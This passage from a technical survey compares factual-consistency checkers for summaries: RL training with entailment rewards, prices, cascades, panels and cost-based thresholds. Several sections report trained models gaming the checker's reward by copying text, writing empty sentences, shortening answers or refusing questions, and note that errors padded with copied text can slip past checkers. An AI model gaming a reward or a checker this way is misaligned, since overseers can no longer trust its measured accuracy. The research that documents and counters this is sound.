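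Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the T5-11B trained on ANLI, the same kind of model that served as TrueTeacher's baseline. The summariser was another large T5, which had first learned to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the journalists' own. For each finished summary, it received the reward

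(1 − α) × log P(entailment) − α × drift

where P(entailment) is the probability that the checker assigns to the article supporting the summary. Drift measures how far the summariser's word choices have moved from those of the original model. This penalty is meant to stop the summariser from forgetting how to summarise, and α sets its weight.

Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per model, and the automatic measures cover the full test set:

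| Summariser | Checker accepts | Raters find fully supported | Raters find the main point covered | Average length (words) | Words that appear in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Trained only on summaries that the checker accepts | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Checker as reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
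| Checker as reward, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

The summaries did improve with the weaker penalty. The raters found about twice as many fully supported as before, and more of them covered the main point. The summaries also became shorter and copied slightly more from the source, but this did little harm, perhaps because the originals contained so many invented details. Removing unsupported summaries from the training data, which discarded 40% of it, helped far less.

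Training also made the checker almost useless for judging this summariser. The raters rejected 43.4% of the final summaries, while the checker flagged only 5.3%, so it caught at most about one in eight of the unsupported ones. By the same calculation, it could have caught up to half of the original summariser's unsupported summaries. These figures are rough, because the human sample is small and the raters were told to reject any slight deviation. But they show why true-positive and true-negative rates measured before training no longer apply afterwards, since the errors that remain are mostly ones the checker accepts.

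### Copying, saying less and refusing

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models with more freedom. They trained LLMs to write long answers from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted. The task is similar to summarisation because every sentence needs support from the supplied text.

Copying from the source is the easiest way for a summariser to raise its reward from a checker. Before training, the checker rejected Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences 3.7 times as often as those the model copied. Even a perfect checker would reward copying, because copied sentences contain fewer errors. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked errors in 12.2% of the sentences that LLMs wrote themselves and 1.9% of the copied ones.

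Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways. The drift penalty below works like the one from Roit and colleagues, and the copying penalty lowers the reward for copied text. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one the checker scores higher.

| Training | Sentences accepted | Text copied | Length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts included |
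|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference pairs | 94.6% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts with only the question as its source, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. When the model was trained with the reward alone, the checker accepted almost everything it wrote, but its answers shrank to about one short sentence, most of it copied, and contained far fewer of the facts a good answer needs. Each penalty blocked one shortcut but encouraged another. The copying penalty, for example, led the model to refuse nearly two-thirds of the questions.

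Part of the problem is that the standard training method rewards whole answers. It compares several answers to the same question and reinforces every word of the better-scoring ones, including any copied or empty sentences. Among the sentences whose probability the method would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, close to the 75.5% for well-supported sentences that the model had written itself.

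Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards sentences separately:

1. A sentence earns nothing if the model copied it, if it is empty, or if the checker rejects it.
2. Any other sentence earns more the more confident the checker is.
3. Training compares each sentence's credit with the average over all sentences in eight answers to the same question, and reinforces only those above it.

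They tried this with four LLMs on five sets of questions. It was the only method that made the models' own sentences more reliable and also increased the number of supported ones in every case. At the median, the error rate of these sentences fell by 38%, as measured by an LLM judge not used in training. The number of supported sentences rose by 46% at the median, as measured by a different version of MiniCheck. Human annotators confirmed the fall in errors. Two LLM judges compared whole answers and rated those from this method about equal to the untrained model's. They did not prefer any of the other trained models to the untrained one.

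The method would need changes for summaries. A summary usually isn't written to answer a question, so the test for empty sentences would have to compare them with something else, perhaps the article's headline. Refusing all credit for copied sentences could also be harmful where exact wording matters, as in a summary of a contract.

Rewarding individual sentences creates other opportunities for reward hacking. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a method that uses HHEM-2.1 during training to score each sentence of a small model's reasoning. The method also checks for reward hacking by measuring how similar each sentence is to the text before it, presumably because a model could otherwise collect rewards by repeating a sentence that had already passed. The training samples were much shorter than with the standard method, averaging 231 tokens instead of 1,805 for one model.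 Shorter samples save computing time, but given Pham and colleagues' results, a developer would want to know what the model had stopped writing.

In all three experiments, the reward came from a trained classifier. An LLM judge would probably encourage copying too, since copied sentences are well supported whichever checker is used, and in Godbole and Jia's tests GPT-4-turbo was also lenient towards copied wording, like the classifiers. Testing a trained summariser with a second checker, as Pham and colleagues did, is useful but doesn't fully replace human labels, because a summariser that has learned to surround small errors with copied text could get past both checkers.

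## What does each kind cost, and does combining them help?

Ranking or training summarisers takes thousands or millions of verdicts, so the price of each verdict matters. GPT-6 Astra costs almost 190 times as much per claim as the decision model Jev. Users can combine checkers by sending only some claims to an expensive one, or by having several cheap ones vote. Such combinations can cost far less than using a frontier LLM for every claim, but so far they have added little accuracy.

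### Prices

Do Rosario and Atef counted the tokens in their test of 495 claims and applied the list prices of September 2026:

| Checker | Per thousand claims | Per million claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.048 | $48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | $8.93 | $8,930 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | $10.70 | $10,700 |

Most of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra comes from its input, which consists of the instructions, the claim and the document. The two effort settings differ by about 35 output tokens per claim and $1.77 per thousand claims, which implies a price of about $50 per million output tokens. At low effort, the model wrote ten tokens per claim, so output accounts for about $0.50 of the $8.93 cost per thousand claims. Because input accounts for the rest, the cost rises almost in proportion to the length of the document. These requests averaged only 843 tokens, so checking claims against a long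 report would cost many times more.

Checking each claim separately multiplies the cost again. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking every fact in a summary that dense would cost $0.23 to $0.37 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.002 with Jev.

A small classifier can be cheaper still. In MiniCheck's 2024 test, checking a thousand claims cost roughly $0.02 with the classifier and $8 with GPT-4, so the price of using a frontier LLM for this has hardly changed since. But the classifier's figure assumes that the rented machine is always busy. Someone who checks a thousand claims a day would pay about five cents for Jev, probably less than the cost of renting a GPU for an hour. A model as small as MiniCheck can also run on an ordinary computer, though more slowly.

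Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared several decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper LLM than GPT-6 Astra. Each checker judged 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth, 900 of them summaries:

| Checker | Price per thousand responses | Average delay | Balanced accuracy, all responses | Balanced accuracy, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
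| Decider v1.1 | $0.034 | 0.34 s | 82.7% | 72% |
| Jev | $0.083 | 0.28 s | 82.5% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4.10 | 2.00 s | 82.7% | 82% |

Decider, Jev and GPT-6 Sol are tied over all responses, and Decider costs less than a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Sol. On summaries, GPT-6 Sol leads the other two by eight to ten points. The gap is wider on responses written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where Decider scored 54%, Jev 66% and GPT-6 Sol 80%. A higher price doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Clef cost twelve times as much as Decider and scored 68.2% over all responses.

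*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap on 400 summaries from HaluEval, an older collection in which an LLM wrote the faulty versions on purpose. Jev agreed with 69.8% of the labels and GPT-5.4 with 69.3%. The RAGTruth result probably deserves more weight, because errors that an LLM makes unintentionally are a better guide to ordinary use.

### Delay, privacy and repeatability

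In Li and colleagues' tests, Jev's median reply time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. The slowest 5% of replies took more than 0.24 seconds with Jev and more than 3.86 seconds with GPT-6 Astra. The difference matters if a reader is waiting for the summary, but not if the checks run overnight.

A hosted checker also receives the full source document, which may rule it out for patient records or confidential contracts. MiniCheck, Nimble and Decider have downloadable weights, so an organisation can run them on its own machines, though the largest versions of Nimble and Decider need expensive hardware.

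Downloaded weights also stay the same. The provider of a hosted model can update or withdraw it, so a rise in a summariser's measured error rate might come from a change in the checker. Because Jev's default setting follows the latest release, Do Rosario and Atef named its exact version in every request. Hobbs and Hinson also used dated versions, but warn that a provider could still retire them and make an exact rerun impossible. Many requests don't specify a version. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, could name a fixed version for only two of the models they tested.

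Choosing a judge with fixed weights does not necessarily reduce accuracy. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which studies deception in games between AI agents, used the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B as its judge partly because the model's weights are fixed. The model also agreed with the human annotators more closely than any other judge tested, including hosted ones.

Jev changes a few verdicts on a repeat run even without an update, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch got identical probabilities from Decider in two runs a few minutes apart. Anyone relying on a hosted checker should keep a set of labelled summaries and rerun it regularly.

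### How a cascade works

A cascade sends every claim to a cheap checker and only some claims to an expensive one. With Jev and GPT-6 Astra it works as follows:

1. Jev returns the probability *p* that the document supports the claim.
2. A program calculates Jev's confidence, the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 both give a confidence of 0.97.
3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, say 0.8, Jev's verdict stands.
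4. Otherwise the program sends the same claim and document to GPT-6 Astra and uses that verdict.

A claim with *p* = 0.62 would therefore go to GPT-6 Astra. Do Rosario and Atef used their stored verdicts to calculate how this cascade would have performed. For comparison, they also sent GPT-6 Astra a similar share of claims chosen at random, and calculated the result of sending it exactly the claims Jev got wrong.

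| Method | Claims passed on | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Price per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 0% | 73.27% | 23.2% | $0.048 |
| Cascade | 29.9% | 74.10% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Random choice | 30.9% | 73.36% | about 20% | $2.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 100% | 73.83% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Perfect choice | 20.2% | 82.91% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

(The share of unsupported claims accepted under random choice follows from the rates of the two models.)

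The cascade cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and scored about the same (a difference of 0.27 points, with a 95% interval from −3.85 to 4.15). But choosing at random between the two models' verdicts did about as well, as expected when both models are equally accurate. Judged on accuracy, Jev alone was the best value, at about a sixtieth of the cascade's cost.

The stronger argument for the cascade is that it accepted fewer unsupported claims than Jev, although the evidence for this difference is borderline. However, its acceptance rate for unsupported claims was about five percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

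The last row of the table shows how much better a cascade could be if it chose the right claims to pass on. Jev's probability separates supported claims from unsupported ones well (ROC-AUC 0.868). Its confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones less well (0.722), and a cascade depends on that second ability. Choosing claims by confidence beat choosing them at random at all six shares that Do Rosario and Atef tried, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but only one of those gains was outside the range expected from chance.

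Researchers can also overstate a cascade's performance by choosing its threshold on the same claims they use to score it. Do Rosario and Atef got their 74.10% by choosing the threshold on four-fifths of the claims, testing it on the remaining fifth, and rotating until they had tested every claim. When they chose the threshold on the same claims they scored, they got 75.82% at only $1.62 per thousand. The additional 1.72 points came entirely from picking the setting that happened to suit those claims. Do Rosario had featured the 75.82% result in an earlier article, which the paper corrects.

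A cascade is more useful when the expensive model is clearly better on the claims it receives. Li and colleagues tested a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra, mainly on choosing the better of two responses. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade sent 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the price. In a wider set of judgements, the two models were almost equally accurate where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 (94.7% for Jev, 94.4% for GPT-6 Astra). Where Jev's confidence was lower, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate (75.0%, against 67.7% for Jev).

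The saving shrinks as the cheap model gets worse. On two new sets of tasks, Jev trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14 points. The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but it had to send 74% of the pairs on to that model and cut the price by only a quarter.

Liu and colleagues built a cascade entirely from decision models. On RAGTruth, Decider judged every response and passed the roughly one-fifth it was least confident about to Jev. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the cascade scored 84.2%, 1.6 points above Decider alone (95% interval 0.4 to 2.8), at 1.3% of GPT-6 Sol's price. Some of the gain may have come from correcting Decider's leniency, since Decider missed 31.5% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the good ones. A stricter threshold for Decider might have achieved the same at no extra cost. The result covers all of RAGTruth, not just its summaries, on which both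 models were much weaker.

### When voting helps

In a panel, several checkers judge the same claim and a rule combines their verdicts. If three checkers are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors. FACTS Grounding averages three judges for a different reason, to dilute each judge's preference for its own company's models.

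Checkers share many errors. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of Do Rosario and Atef's 495 claims, three times as many as independent errors would produce. Rao and Callison-Burch found even more overlap when models graded essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, three LLMs gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. Panels brought no significant gain over the best single judge, and cascades that started with Jev and used similar low-priced LLMs gained at most 2.7 points. These grading tasks involve more subjective judgement than checking a summary, so the overlap may be smaller for factual consistency.

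A simple majority vote can be less accurate than the best single checker, because two weaker checkers can outvote a stronger one. In Liu and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, the majority vote of the three most accurate decision models scored below the best of them. A developer who still wants a majority of three can get the same verdicts at lower cost by running two checkers first and the third only when they disagree. In that study, this cut the cost by about half.

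RAIM, a 2026 method by Onofri and Di Pietro, learns how much weight to give each member. As Hobbs and Hinson describe it, the panel consists of ten open-weight LLMs with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. A logistic regression combines their outputs, in a form like this:

log-odds that the claim is supported = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the judges' outputs, and the regression learns b and the weights from labelled examples. The weights can account for a judge that adds little information because its verdicts mostly match another's. On eight benchmarks, RAIM's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below a frontier judge's, and RAIM cost about 1/64 as much. Jev saves more, but a user can run all ten of RAIM's models privately and keep them unchanged.

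### GauntletScore

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, combines two commercial decision models, A and B, with a frontier LLM, C. It breaks each claim into parts and sends A and B closed questions about the parts. If both classify the claim as supported with high confidence, GauntletScore accepts it. Otherwise, it also queries C. Evidence that contradicts the claim counts only if two of the three models agree on it, and a weighted vote settles other disagreements.

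GauntletScore scored 79.51% on LLM-AggreFact, level with the best published average of 79.5%. Its largest lead was on the long CNN/DailyMail articles, where it scored 76.45%, about six points above FactCG, the next best. That lead is uncertain because only 57 of the summaries there were inconsistent. GauntletScore caught 33 of them, and A alone caught 21. In eight of the 15 cases that GauntletScore got right and A got wrong, reading the summary one sentence at a time exposed the wrong detail.

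Most of this performance seems to come from C, the frontier LLM. On the sample of claims that C also judged alone, GauntletScore scored only 0.37 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.66 to 1.37. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries in that sample, C scored 75.0% and GauntletScore 77.1%, a difference that could also be due to chance. A user who already pays for C has little reason to expect the combination to be more accurate.

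GauntletScore makes different errors from C. It accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but rejected 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. If 900 of 1,000 claims are supported, that means about 24 fewer false alarms and two more missed errors. GauntletScore also records the answers behind each verdict, which helps a reviewer find the faulty part.

Combining A, B and C is unlikely to be much cheaper than using C alone, because A and B settled only 20% of the claims and C still had to check the rest. However, the shared verdict of A and B was right on 98.7% of the claims they settled, so a developer who mainly wants to save money could use the same method with a looser threshold.

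### Choosing a rule by the cost of errors

Do Rosario and Atef's counts are detailed enough to compare four ways of using Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 claims, of which 900 are supported. Someone rereads every rejected claim, which takes two minutes and costs $1, and always reaches the right verdict. Every unsupported claim that gets through costs $5 in a casual news digest or $50 in a product for professional clients. These totals include the price of the checkers:

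| Rule | Claims to reread | Errors missed | Total cost at $5 per missed error | Total cost at $50 per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only if both models reject | 202 | 25 | $330 | $1,467 |
| Jev alone | 240 | 23 | $357 | $1,402 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 325 | 14 | $405 | $1,041 |
| Reject if either model rejects | 364 | 12 | $431 | $977 |
| Reread everything | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
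| Check nothing | 0 | 100 | $500 | $5,000 |

The news digest should reject a claim only if both models reject it. The professional publisher should reject a claim if either model does, but this would save only $23 compared with having a person reread everything. The small lead over GPT-6 Astra alone is also uncertain, because it rests on four unsupported claims out of 198.

The price of the models hardly affects the choice, because GPT-6 Astra adds about $9 to the bill, while the extra rereading it causes costs $85. GPT-6 Astra is cheaper overall than Jev if a missed error costs more than about $10.

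With a probability, a publisher can set the threshold directly. Accepting a claim costs (1 − *p*) × M on average, where M is the cost of a missed error, and rejecting it costs R, the price of rereading. Accepting is cheaper if

*p* > 1 − R / M

The threshold is therefore 0.8 for the news digest and 0.98 for the professional publisher.

This formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, and Jev's are not accurate enough to set a threshold of 0.98. It gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for 112 of the 495 claims and was wrong on ten of them. It also tended to be overconfident for probabilities between 0.92 and 0.98. A safer method is to label a few hundred claims from the publisher's own summaries, count the false alarms and missed errors at each threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. The result should then be checked on a second labelled sample, because tuning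 can make a method look better than it is, as it did with Do Rosario and Atef's cascade.
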